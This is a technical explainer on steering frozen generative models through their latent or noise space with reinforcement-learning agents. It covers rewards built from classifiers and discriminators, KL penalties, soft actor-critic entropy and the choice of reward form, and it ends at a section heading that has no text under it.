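# Steering a frozen generative model through its latent space with reinforcement learning: rewards built from classifiers and discriminators

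## Generators, latent vectors and the reinforcement-learning set-up

A generative model is a neural network that learns from examples (photographs, 3D shapes, recordings of robot movements) to produce new items of the same kind. Many such models turn a list of random numbers into an output, and a different list gives a different output. Latent-space steering controls a trained model by choosing those numbers without changing the model's weights. In the reinforcement-learning version, a second, much smaller network called the agent learns by trial and error which numbers to feed in. Its reward comes from other networks that score the output, typically a classifier for the wanted content and a discriminator for realism.

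In *Controlling the Latent Space of GANs through Reinforcement Learning* (Abbasian, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2023), for example, the agent receives a picture of a handwritten 5 and the instruction "+2". It then picks five numbers that should make a frozen generator produce an image of a 7.

### Generators, discriminators and classifiers

Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines a generator as a differentiable function G that turns a list of numbers z into an output G(z). The list z is the latent vector, and the distribution it is sampled from during training is the prior. The prior is usually a standard normal, so each entry of z comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A trained generator is frozen when its weights are no longer updated, and the same z then always gives the same output.

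A generative adversarial network (GAN) gets its generator from a contest between two networks. The generator makes fakes from latent vectors. The discriminator D takes an item and outputs the probability that it came from the real training data. Each training step draws a batch of real items x and a batch of latent vectors z, then adjusts both networks slightly. The discriminator's adjustment lowers the cost

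−½ E[log D(x)] − ½ E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for an average. This is the ordinary cost for a classifier with two classes, real and fake. The generator could simply try to raise the same quantity, but its gradient vanishes whenever the discriminator rejects fakes with confidence. The practical version therefore lowers −½ E[log D(G(z))], which gives the generator a strong signal exactly when it is losing. Goodfellow compares the pair to a counterfeiter and the police. In theory the contest ends with fakes that follow the distribution of the real data and a discriminator that outputs ½ for everything. The proof does not carry over to real networks, and GANs are hard to train.

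Developers commonly discard the discriminator after training, but steering keeps it because its output can serve as a realism score. Many later GANs, including the digit generator, train with loss functions that let the discriminator output any number rather than a probability, so the score's scale differs from one GAN to the next.

The classifier is trained separately on labelled examples. For handwritten digits, it outputs ten probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier confidence is the probability for the wanted digit. The probabilities add up to one even for a meaningless scribble, which is one reason to score realism as well.

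### Diffusion and flow models as fixed maps

Diffusion models have displaced GANs in much of image generation. The network learns to remove noise from corrupted training examples, and it generates a sample by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. In the original procedure, each step also adds a little new noise, so the output is not a function G(z) of the starting noise alone.

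Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that sampling doesn't require fresh noise at each step. Each step of their sampler adds three terms: the network's current estimate of the clean output, a term that points back towards the current noisy version, and random noise of size σ. The same trained network works for a range of σ. When σ is zero at every step, the sampler is known as DDIM, and the starting noise fully determines the output.

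*Diffusion Models* (2025) describes flow matching as learning a velocity field that carries points deterministically from a simple source distribution to the data. In the common straight-line form, training mixes a noise vector w and a real example a into (1 − τ)w + τa and trains the network to predict the velocity a − w. Generation then starts at a noise vector and follows the learned velocities in small steps. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the random diffusion process has a deterministic counterpart, the probability flow equation, with the same distribution of points at every moment.

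A diffusion or flow model with deterministic sampling is also a generator G, with its starting noise as the latent vector. Steering the model through this noise is called noise-space steering. The main practical difference is the size of the latent vector. The digit generator takes 5 numbers, while a diffusion model's starting noise has as many entries as the item it turns into. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on a compressed version of the picture, that is 16,384 entries.

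### Where the prior puts its vectors

In high dimensions, typical latent vectors drawn from a standard normal lie at a distance of about √d from the origin, where d is the number of entries. For d = 512, a common size in GANs, √d is about 22.6. The density is highest at the origin, but the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows like r to the power d − 1, and this growth outweighs the falling density until r is close to √d.

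Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves that a vector of d independent standard Gaussian entries has a length close to √d. Each squared entry averages 1, so the squared length averages d. Wegner then shows that the average length lies within 1/√d of √d and that the variance of the length never exceeds 2 for any d. In simulations of 100 draws each, the average length was 10.10 for d = 100 and 1000.03 for d = 1,000,000, with a variance near one half in both cases. At d = 512, a variance of one half puts the length of nearly every draw between about 20.5 and 24.8. The spread shrinks relative to the length as d grows. Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRN*, put it at about 13% of the typical length for 28 entries and 0.1% for the 506,880 entries of one video model's noise.

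This geometry matters because training uses only vectors from the shell. In *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) stretched or shrank the starting noise for Stable Diffusion, whose typical length is √16,384 = 128, without changing its direction. As the length moved away from 128, the images scored worse on a standard measure of realism, and a separate classifier could identify fewer of them. The tolerance varies a good deal between models, though. Liu and colleagues tested two large robot models and found that one failed once the noise was more than 5% too long or too short, while the other kept working from 0.1 to 1.2 times the typical length.

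A search can easily leave the shell of radius about √d. Two independent draws are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so the point halfway between them has length about √(d/2), which is 16 for d = 512. Penalising latent vectors for low probability density makes the problem worse, because the density peaks at the origin and the penalty pulls the search inwards. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) point this out in *PULSE*, a method for sharpening blurred photographs of faces, and confine their search to the sphere of radius √d instead.

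A latent vector can have the right length and still be atypical of a standard normal distribution. For example, a vector whose entries are all 1 has length √d, but a standard normal would practically never produce it. The length rule also applies only to inputs that follow a normal distribution. StyleGAN, a family of image GANs, first converts z into an intermediate vector, which many steering methods act on instead. *Mining the manifolds of deep generative models for multiple data-consistent solutions* (2022) tested whether these intermediate vectors follow a standard normal, as PULSE had assumed, found that they do not, and argued against constraining them to the sphere.

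### The steering problem in the terms of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a state, takes an action and gets a reward, and it must learn from the rewards which actions suit which states. Steering a generative model is a reinforcement-learning problem if we treat everything between the latent vector and the score as the environment.

- The state is whatever the agent gets to work from. This may be an input, such as the digit and the number to add, or the current latent vector.
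- The action is a latent vector or a shift of one. In *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026), for instance, the agent receives a latent vector drawn from the prior and outputs a correction to it.
- The environment is the frozen generator together with the scoring networks.
- The reward is a single number computed from the scores, most often a weighted sum, which makes it a composite reward.

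Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea for robots in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*. If r(s, a) is the reward for output a in state s, they define a new reward r′(s, z) = r(s, G(s, z)), where G is the generator and z is the latent vector. They redefine the robot's response in the same way, as a function of s and z. The result is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem whose actions are latent vectors, so virtually any existing algorithm applies.

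Many of these problems last a single step. The agent gets a digit, picks z and receives its reward, and its choice has no effect on the next digit. This is called a contextual bandit problem. For each state s, the agent only has to find the z with the highest expected immediate reward, so it doesn't need to plan ahead. Papers often use the multi-step formulation anyway. *RL-GAN-Net* (Sarmad, Lee and Kim, 2019), which completes partial 3D scans by steering a generator of shapes, defines its reward as a discounted sum over future steps, although each training step fetches a new scan from the dataset. This does no harm in principle, because if the next state does not depend on z, the future terms add the same expected amount to every choice of z and don't change which one is best. Planning ahead does matter for robots, since each movement changes the situation that follows, and for agents that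 reach their latent vector through a series of shifts.

### Actor-critic learning

Most of these systems use actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. The actor maps a state to a latent vector. The critic, written Q(s, z), predicts the reward for choosing z in state s, plus any later rewards if the episode continues. In each training cycle, the actor outputs a z, usually with some random variation to explore, the environment returns a reward, and the state, action and reward are stored in memory. The critic is then fitted to the stored rewards by least-squares regression, and the actor is adjusted towards latent vectors with higher predicted reward.

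That last step uses only the critic's gradient. The critic is in effect a learned, differentiable substitute for the generator, the classifier and the discriminator, which the method never differentiates.

Four algorithms recur in this literature:

- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is the cycle just described with one critic and an actor that gives one definite answer per state. Sarmad and colleagues use it.
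- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), the choice of Abbasian and colleagues, trains two critics and relies on the lower estimate of future reward, because an actor that climbs a critic's predictions tends to find the places where they are too high.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) has an actor that outputs a distribution over latent vectors and adds a bonus for keeping that distribution spread out; *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) applies it to starting noise.
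- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes actions that did better than expected more probable, limits how far each update can move the actor, and needs fresh trials after every round of updates.

In a strictly one-step episode there is no future reward to estimate, so TD3's use of the lower of two critics' estimates has no effect, and the method comes close to plain DDPG. Whether the actor is deterministic or stochastic matters more. After training, a DDPG or TD3 actor returns a single latent vector for each input, and so a single output, even when thousands of outputs would be acceptable.

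### Other ways to choose a latent vector

The simplest alternative is to draw many vectors from the prior, score the outputs and keep the best. Every candidate is then typical of the prior. The number of draws needed depends on how rare good outputs are. If a share p of draws is acceptable, the probability that N draws all fail is (1 − p)^N. A generator that produces the ten digits equally often needs ten draws on average to make a 7. If only one draw in 10,000 is acceptable, a 95% chance of getting at least one acceptable output takes about 30,000 draws.

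Gradient ascent uses more information. *CoachGAN*, by Brodie, Rasmussen and colleagues, starts from a random z, computes how the discriminator score of G(z) would change with each entry of z, moves z a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. The best results came from 50 to 100 small steps. Changing the picture directly instead of z added a noise-like pattern that fooled the discriminator but left the image blurred and full of artefacts. The comparison rests on example pictures, but it gives a good reason to search in latent space, because the generator limits what the search can produce. Gradient ascent needs every network in the chain to be differentiable and open to inspection, and it starts afresh for each output. This can be slow with a large diffusion model. Samuel and colleagues report that SeedSelect, an earlier method that optimises the starting noise, took up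 to five minutes per image.

Evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate vector. The cross-entropy method draws a population of vectors from a normal distribution, keeps the best-scoring fraction, fits a new normal distribution to those, and draws again. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (Patil, Biza and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of two ways to search for a single good noise vector for a robot. CMA-ES, a related method, also learns which entries of the vector should vary together.

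Like random drawing and evolutionary search, reinforcement learning needs no gradients through the generator. The method of Wagenmaker and colleagues only submits a noise vector and observes the result, so it could in principle steer a proprietary model through its public interface. It also avoids passing gradients back through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable. Once trained, a reinforcement-learning agent is faster than random drawing or evolutionary search because it handles a new input in one pass. Sarmad and colleagues complete a shape in milliseconds, whereas earlier work ran an optimisation for every batch of inputs.

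Neither advantage is always decisive. In the digit experiment, the experimenters trained every component themselves as a neural network, so they could have computed exact gradients instead of training a critic to approximate them. One-pass answers are also possible without reinforcement learning. *Golden RPG* (2026) describes Golden Noise, a small trained network that corrects an image model's starting noise to suit a text prompt and adds less than a second to generation.

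The agent has to be trained before it produces anything useful, and the digit agent trained for 500,000 steps. At one generated image per step, random drawing would produce about 50,000 wanted digits from the same number of images, at ten tries each. The agent also adds networks and settings that can affect the results. Patil and colleagues count one actor and between two and ten critics in the method of Wagenmaker and colleagues. On one simulated task, they found that a version with two layers of 64 units beat the published result, while one with two layers of 512 failed. If the criterion changes, the agent has to be trained again, whereas someone who has stored a thousand random draws with their outputs can rescore them with little work.

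## What a reward built from a classifier and a discriminator asks for

For an output x = G(z), the usual composite reward is a weighted sum,

r(x) = w_C · c(x) + w_D · d(x).

Here c(x) is the classifier term, such as the confidence for the target class, d(x) is the discriminator term, and w_C and w_D are fixed weights. What a fully trained agent produces depends on this formula, on whether training penalizes departures from the prior, and on the form each term takes. For example, a probability and its logarithm rank outputs in the same order, but they can lead an agent to produce quite different mixtures of outputs.

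### Maximising the reward alone

For a given input, the agent draws its latent vector z from a distribution π(z), and the expected reward is the average of r(G(z)) over those draws. This average reaches the highest possible score only if every draw does. If the best latent vector scores 0.95 and the next best 0.94, any probability on the second lowers the average, so the optimal agent always picks the first. Losing diversity is therefore the correct way to maximize expected reward. If several latent vectors tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal, including always using the same one.

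Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make this argument about language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They argue that an agent would end up producing only the top-scoring output even if it had tried every possible output and its reward captured human preferences perfectly, so the problem is separate from poor exploration and faulty rewards. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the collapse to the objective itself.

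How much it matters that an agent converges on one output depends on the use. Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best one. A robot also needs only one good movement at a time. But an agent that always produces the same handwritten 7 is no use to someone who wants a thousand different ones.

This objective doesn't include the prior either. A latent vector that the prior would almost never produce earns the same reward as a typical one if their outputs score equally well, so the reward discourages drift away from the prior only if the scoring networks happen to give the resulting outputs lower scores.

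### A penalty for leaving the prior

The standard remedy subtracts a penalty for the distance between the agent's distribution π and the prior p:

J(π) = E_π[r(G(z))] − β · KL(π ‖ p).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π ‖ p) is the average of log π(z) − log p(z) over the agent's draws. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify a given departure from p.

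The optimum follows in two steps. First, r equals β · log exp(r/β), which allows us to put everything under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β · E_π[log π(z) − log(p(z) · exp(r(G(z))/β))].

The product p(z) · exp(r(G(z))/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not integrate to one. Dividing it by its integral Z gives a distribution π*, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

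The agent has no influence on the first term. The second is never positive, and it is zero only if π = π*. The unique optimum is therefore

π*(z) = p(z) · exp(r(G(z))/β) / Z.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity for language models. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian inference, in which the generator's prior is the starting belief, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the belief updated on that evidence.

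If a generator produces the ten digits equally often, and the reward is 1 for a 7 and 0 for anything else, the optimal agent produces a 7 with probability e^(1/β) / (e^(1/β) + 9). This probability is 23% for β = 1, 94% for β = 0.2 and 99.96% for β = 0.1. In each case, the different styles of 7 appear in the same proportions as in the generator's ordinary output.

A small β can still bring back the collapse. Under π*, the density ratio of two latent vectors is their ratio under the prior multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), so when β is small, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in frequency. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude that when a penalised agent loses its diversity at such settings, it has often found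 exactly the distribution its designers specified.

The result carries over from latent vectors to outputs. If we draw latent vectors from the prior and keep each one with a probability proportional to exp(r(G(z))/β), the vectors we keep follow π*. Their outputs are the generator's outputs filtered by the same rule, so they follow a distribution proportional to p_G(x) exp(r(x)/β), where p_G is the generator's output distribution. *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any generator that is a fixed function of its noise. The function need not be invertible or smooth, and the result doesn't require computing p_G(x), which is usually impossible for a GAN.

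### The discriminator as a density ratio

The discriminator from GAN training fits into this formula unusually well. Consider one particular output x that occurs with density p_data(x) in the real data and p_G(x) among the generator's fakes. The discriminator's average cost at x is proportional to

−p_data(x) · log D(x) − p_G(x) · log(1 − D(x)).

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the ideal discriminator, D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)). Its logit, ℓ(x) = log(D(x) / (1 − D(x))), is then

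ℓ(x) = log(p_data(x) / p_G(x)).

With the logit as the reward and β = 1, the optimal agent chooses latent vectors so that the frozen generator's outputs follow p_G(x) · exp(ℓ(x)) = p_data(x), the distribution of the real data.

*Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* (Che, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a method called discriminator-driven latent sampling. The method uses gradient ascent on log p(z) + ℓ(G(z)) rather than a trained agent, and adds a little random noise at each step so that the search does not settle at a maximum. After enough steps, the vectors it visits approximately follow the target distribution.

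They tested it on a generator trained to imitate 25 clusters of points in the plane. The share of points close to a cluster centre rose from 70% to 98%, and the average number of clusters covered stayed at 24.8. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they improved an existing GAN's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 21.7 to 15.4. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The discriminator evidently contained information about the generator's errors that ordinary sampling does not use.

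An ideal logit compares the real data with this generator's fakes, so it is not an absolute measure of realism. It is high for outputs that the generator produces too rarely, and it would be zero everywhere for a perfect generator.

### Real data of the wanted class

Now add a classifier. Let C(x) be its confidence in the wanted class y, and suppose it equals the true probability of y given x in the real data. With the reward log C(x) + ℓ(x) and β = 1, the optimal agent's outputs follow

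p_G(x) · C(x) · p_data(x) / p_G(x) = C(x) · p_data(x),

up to a constant. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of real items of class y. A composite reward of this form, with both weights equal to β, therefore has an exact meaning: the agent should reproduce the real 7s, in all their variety and in their natural proportions.

With other weights, the target becomes

p_G(x)^(1−a) · p_data(x)^a · C(x)^b, where a = w_D/β and b = w_C/β.

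The weights act as inverse temperatures, which sharpen a distribution as they rise. Only each weight's ratio to β matters, so halving β has the same effect as doubling both weights.

Raising b makes the agent favour unmistakable examples. At b = 1, an output that could equally be a 1 or a 7 has half the relative weight of an unmistakable 7. At b = 10 it has about a thousandth, and the agent leaves out the untidy 7s that people write. The exponent a controls how far the agent corrects the generator. The agent makes no correction at a = 0, corrects exactly at a = 1, and overcorrects above 1. If the generator produces some style of 7 half as often as it should, then a = 3 multiplies that style's frequency by eight, which makes it four times too common relative to styles the generator gets right.

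### When the reading fails

The discriminator has to be close to optimal against the generator that the agent is steering, since a discriminator trained against a different generator estimates a different density ratio. Errors in the discriminator's logit have an exponential effect on the density, so a logit that is too high by 2 makes an output about seven times too frequent.

Many GANs, including Wasserstein GANs, also use losses for which the ideal score is not a density ratio. Che and colleagues show that a Wasserstein GAN's generator and ideal score together are not enough to recover the data distribution. They argue that treating the score as a logit is still a reasonable approximation, and doing so raised the Inception Score of a small Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10 from 3.07 to 3.61. The Inception Score is higher when a standard classifier recognises the images confidently and the images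 cover many classes.

No weighting can recover items that the generator never produces, because the product is zero wherever p_G(x) is zero. Che and colleagues' exact result assumes that the generator covers everything in the real data, but GANs often omit whole groups of items.

A miscalibrated classifier distorts the target too. Suppose one output has a true probability of 0.9 of being a 7 and another has 0.1. The classifier term should favour the first by a factor of 9, but if an overconfident classifier assigns them 0.999 and 0.001, the factor becomes 999. Overconfidence has a similar effect to an unintended increase in the classifier's weight. On outputs unlike its training data, a classifier's confidence may be unrelated to the true class.

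Omitting the KL penalty does the most damage. The reward log C(x) + ℓ(x) is highest where C(x) · p_data(x) / p_G(x) is largest. Even with a perfect discriminator and a perfect classifier, an agent without the penalty converges on whichever 7 the generator most severely underproduces, which may be an ordinary 7 or a very odd one. The Bayesian reading justifies the reward as one part of a penalised objective, and it gives no reason to expect good results from maximising the reward alone.

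### The entropy bonus in soft actor-critic

The bonus that soft actor-critic (SAC) adds to the reward looks like a substitute for the KL penalty. SAC maximises E_π[r] + α · H(π), where the entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(z). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the relation between the two:

−KL(π ‖ p) = H(π) + E_π[log p(z)].

The entropy bonus supplies the first part but leaves out the second, the only part that contains the prior. SAC's ideal distribution is therefore proportional to exp(r(G(z))/α), without the factor p(z).

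SAC also bounds its actions by passing each entry through a tanh function, which maps it to the interval from −1 to 1 (*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The designer can then rescale this interval to run from −m to m. On a bounded range, an entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, up to a constant (*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, 2019). Where changing the action doesn't change the reward, SAC therefore drifts towards latent vectors whose entries are spread evenly between −m and m.

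Those vectors generally have the wrong length. An entry drawn uniformly from −m to m has an average square of m²/3, so a vector of d entries has a typical length of m · √(d/3). For d = 512, that is 13 if m = 1 and 39 if m = 3, but vectors drawn from the prior have lengths near 22.6. Setting m = √3, about 1.73, corrects the length. The entries still don't follow a bell curve, because none exceeds 1.73 in absolute value, while about 8% of the entries of a standard normal vector do.

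A designer can restore the missing part by adding α · log p(z) to the reward, which for a standard normal prior means subtracting α/2 times the squared length of z. On its own, this term would pull the agent towards the origin, the problem that Menon and colleagues identified in searches for a single vector. The entropy bonus pushes outwards, and when the rest of the reward is constant, the two balance exactly when the agent's distribution matches the prior. An actor that returns one definite vector, as in DDPG and TD3, has no spread, so it lacks this outward push. Its KL divergence from a normal prior is infinite, so the KL penalty cannot be computed.

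SAC is usually tuned as in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), which adjusts α automatically until the entropy reaches a fixed target. Doubling both reward weights then doubles α as well and leaves the ideal distribution unchanged. The ratio between the weights still matters, but their overall size no longer controls how sharply the agent concentrates.

### Forms of the classifier term

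The Bayesian derivation uses the logarithm of the classifier confidence, but many systems use the confidence itself, multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 30, as in the digit experiment, and β = 1, raising the confidence from 0.9 to 1 adds 3 to the reward and multiplies the target density by e³, about 20. With the logarithm, the same increase multiplies the density by 1/0.9, about 1.11.

A third option is the margin over the strongest rival class, defined here as the logarithm of the ratio of the wanted class's probability to the rival's. The table shows how much each form multiplies the target density as confidence rises, assuming that a single rival class has all the remaining probability.

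| Change in confidence | 30 × probability | Log probability | Log margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 1.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 15 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 1.3 | 1.01 | 10 |

Log probability penalises failure heavily but barely increases between 0.9 and 1, so the discriminator and the prior determine the ranking of outputs that are all clearly 7s. The weighted probability still rewards small gains near 1, where they may reflect the classifier's quirks more than the quality of the digit. It also gives an untrained agent little guidance, since an improvement from 0.001 to 0.01 barely changes the reward. The margin has no upper limit, so it continues to reward extra certainty, which encourages over-optimisation.

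Log probability has its own drawback because it has no lower limit. A confidence of one in a million gives −13.8, and a few such outputs can dominate the critic's least-squares fit. Probability stays between 0 and 1, which makes the critic easier to fit. A designer who prefers it for that reason can limit the distortion with a smaller weight.

### Forms of the discriminator term

The discriminator term can similarly take several forms. The raw logit ℓ(x) fits the theory, while D(x), the sigmoid of the logit, stays between 0 and 1. Two other forms level off only at high logits: log D(x), and a hinge such as min(0, ℓ(x) − 1), which rises with the logit until the logit reaches 1 and is zero above that. With a weight of 1 and β = 1, these forms multiply the target density by the following factors.

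| Form | Logit from −4 to 0 | Logit from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 55 | 55 |
| Sigmoid, D | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| log D | 28 | 2.0 |
| Hinge capped at zero | 55 | 2.7 |

At this weight, the sigmoid gives a convincing output and an obvious fake nearly the same score. The last two forms score bad outputs much as the logit does, but give good ones similar scores.

With log D as the reward, the agent's target is p_G(x) · D(x), which equals p_G(x) · p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)). Where the generator greatly overproduces something, the target is close to p_data(x), so the agent removes the excess fakes. Where the generator greatly underproduces something, the target is close to p_G(x), so the agent doesn't restore the missing variety. This reward gives up exact recovery of the real data, but it also prevents the agent from getting an unlimited reward for an output that the discriminator mistakenly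 scores very highly. That may well make it the better choice when the discriminator is left over from GAN training and nobody has checked it on steered outputs.

### Sums, thresholds and products

Because exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), adding terms in the reward multiplies their effects on the target density. A gain in one term can also offset a loss in another. With a weight of 30 on the class probability and 1 on the logit, a 3-unit rise in the logit offsets a 0.1 drop in class probability. Whether that trade-off is sensible depends on the scale of the discriminator's output.

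A threshold rules out such trades. The reward might be 1 if the confidence exceeds 0.9 and the logit exceeds 0, and 0 otherwise. As β shrinks, the target approaches the prior restricted to latent vectors that pass both tests. Korbak and colleagues discuss the same kind of target for a language model that must never curse, where sentences with curses get probability zero and all others keep their original relative probabilities. Scoring far above the threshold earns no extra reward, which reduces the incentive to exploit the scoring networks' errors.

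Thresholds make learning harder because a near miss gets the same reward as a complete failure. If one prior draw in 10,000 passes, an untrained agent succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts. When successes are this rare, β also needs to be small. In this example, the optimal agent would still fail the tests 31% of the time at β = 0.1, but would almost never fail at β = 0.05. Some shape-completion and face-ageing systems use thresholds within their rewards.

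Equal rewards also preserve the generator's imbalances. If 99% of the acceptable 7s have the same style, lowering β leaves that share unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this by raising the reward of good outputs that the original model rarely produces, until all good outputs are about equally likely. An ideal discriminator logit makes a similar correction, but it restores the frequencies of the real data instead of making them equal.

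Products and harmonic means are less strict ways to require both qualities. An output with C = 1 and D = 0.1 has the same sum, 1.1, as one with C = D = 0.55. Their products are 0.10 and 0.30, and their harmonic means, 2CD/(C + D), are 0.18 and 0.55. Both measures are higher for the balanced output, and the harmonic mean can never exceed twice the lower score. Adding log C and log D ranks outputs the same way as multiplying C by D, so a sum of logarithms already favors balance in the same way.

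Multiplying the raw scores causes two problems. When D is close to zero, raising C barely increases the reward, so an agent that starts with unrealistic outputs gets little help in learning the class. The scores must also be positive, because two negative logits would multiply to a positive reward for a bad output.

### The sign of the reward over several steps

In a one-step problem, adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the best latent vector. It doesn't change π* either, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z. The constant does matter if the agent makes a series of shifts and its choices affect when the episode ends. Reinforcement-learning software normally counts the reward after the end as zero, so an agent gains by continuing if it collects a positive reward at every step, and by stopping if the rewards are negative.

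*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies this effect in robots that learn by imitation, where a discriminator's score D measures how closely each movement resembles an expert's. The common reward −log(1 − D) is always positive. In the paper's example, an expert goes from a first position to a second and then to the goal. An imitator can instead go from the second position back to the first and repeat the opening move before finishing. The step back earns almost nothing, but the imitator collects the reward for the opening move twice. The paper assumes discriminator scores of ½ for the opening move and ⅔ for the final one. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the detour earns a total of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's route.

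The alternative reward, log D, is always negative, which pushes agents to end episodes early. This bias can be strong enough to produce good results on some tasks without any expert demonstrations, so success with such a reward may be weak evidence of the discriminator's quality. The logit can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily identifies the agent's clumsy attempts, so most rewards are negative and agents again learn to end the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by having the discriminator also score the state after the episode ends, so that stopping has a learned value instead of an automatic zero.

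In latent-space steering, using a fixed number of shifts avoids this bias, because every episode then contains the same number of rewards. Another option is to score only the final output. The bias is a danger mainly when the agent can choose when to stop, or when the episode ends once the output is good enough. If each step earns a positive reward, such an agent has a reason to prolong the episode by keeping the output just short of good enough.

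### Sampling the posterior in latent space

A well-chosen target distribution helps only if the agent can represent it. Latent vectors that produce good 7s may lie in several separate regions, and SAC's usual actor, a single squashed Gaussian, cannot cover them all without also covering the gaps between them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this kind of mismatch for pass-or-fail rewards. As β falls, any advantage in pass rate eventually outweighs closeness to the original distribution, and an agent that cannot represent the target tends to settle on a narrow set of outputs that reliably pass. Several recent methods therefore replace the Gaussian actor with a generative model over latent vectors.

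Venkatraman and colleagues use a small diffusion model that generates latent vectors. For each path from noise to a latent vector, training reduces the squared difference between the logarithm of the path's probability under this model and the logarithm of the target density at the endpoint. Like actor-critic learning, this requires only the value of the reward.

One experiment steered two frozen CIFAR-10 generators towards each of the ten classes, with log class probability as the reward and no discriminator term. With a flow-matching generator, the diffusion sampler raised the average log probability from −5.88 to −3.35 and lowered the FID against real images of the target class from 84.8 to 34.3. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based random walk through latent space, reached a higher log probability, −2.80, but a worse FID, 46.7. Adjoint matching, which retrains the generator, had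 the best FID, 19.5. With a GAN, the diffusion sampler's FID was 68.1, compared with 75.3 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

For an exact sampler, the average log probability equals log Z plus the KL divergence from the prior, so it can't be lower than log Z, where Z is the average confidence in the wanted class over the generator's ordinary outputs. If the generator produces the ten classes about equally often, Z is about 1/10 and the minimum is about −2.3. Every method's average was below this on both generators, so the samplers did not reach the posterior, though they moved a long way towards it. Samples that clearly failed probably account for most of the gap.

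In *Amortised Inference through One-Step Implicit Sampling*, Pauline, Tamogashev and colleagues (2026) steered a GAN that makes small pictures of faces from 64 latent numbers, using a reward for matching the caption "a young blond girl". They could measure the gap directly because the problem was small enough for rejection sampling, which is exact but takes a lot of compute.

| Method | Average log reward | FID |
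|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling (exact) | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| Gradient-based random walk | 2.13 | 3.1 |
| One-step sampler | 1.39 | 9.0 |
| Diffusion sampler | 0.99 | 4.3 |

The random walk came close to the exact result but needed many steps per sample. Both trained samplers fell well short of the correct reward. The one-step sampler, which turns noise into a latent vector in a single pass, got a higher reward than the diffusion sampler but a worse FID. Pauline and colleagues also applied their method to handwritten digits, using a weighted sum of class probabilities as exp(r). This sum specifies, for example, "a 3 or a 7" in proportions set by the weights, whereas adding log probabilities would require each image to be both.

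*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. Its agent is a flow model that turns standard normal noise into better noise for a frozen generator, and it is trained to maximise the reward minus an approximate KL penalty. In a text experiment, the reward was a language model's raw probability that a passage was about a given topic. The average reward rose from 0.14 to 0.94, with 2.5 times the computation of running the generator normally. Picking the best of 64 random draws reached 0.96 but took 218 times the normal computation.

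In a second experiment, Shin and colleagues steered a generator of protein structures towards a more varied mix of structural elements. The agent's average score was 0.81, compared with −0.29 for the best of 256 draws and −0.85 without steering. The agent thus reached regions that are rarely sampled from the prior. They note that it still cannot reach outputs outside the generator's range, because the target distribution gives them probability zero.

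The KL term is the difficult part of this approach because a flexible agent often has no formula for the density of its choices, which is needed to calculate its distance from the prior. Shin and colleagues approximate the penalty by the squared difference between the agent's velocity field and one that leaves the noise distribution unchanged. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) has the same target but uses an agent whose random corrections preserve the noise's length. It replaces the KL divergence with an easily computed upper bound that depends only on the average correction the agent predicts.

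## One demonstration in full: adding numbers to handwritten digits

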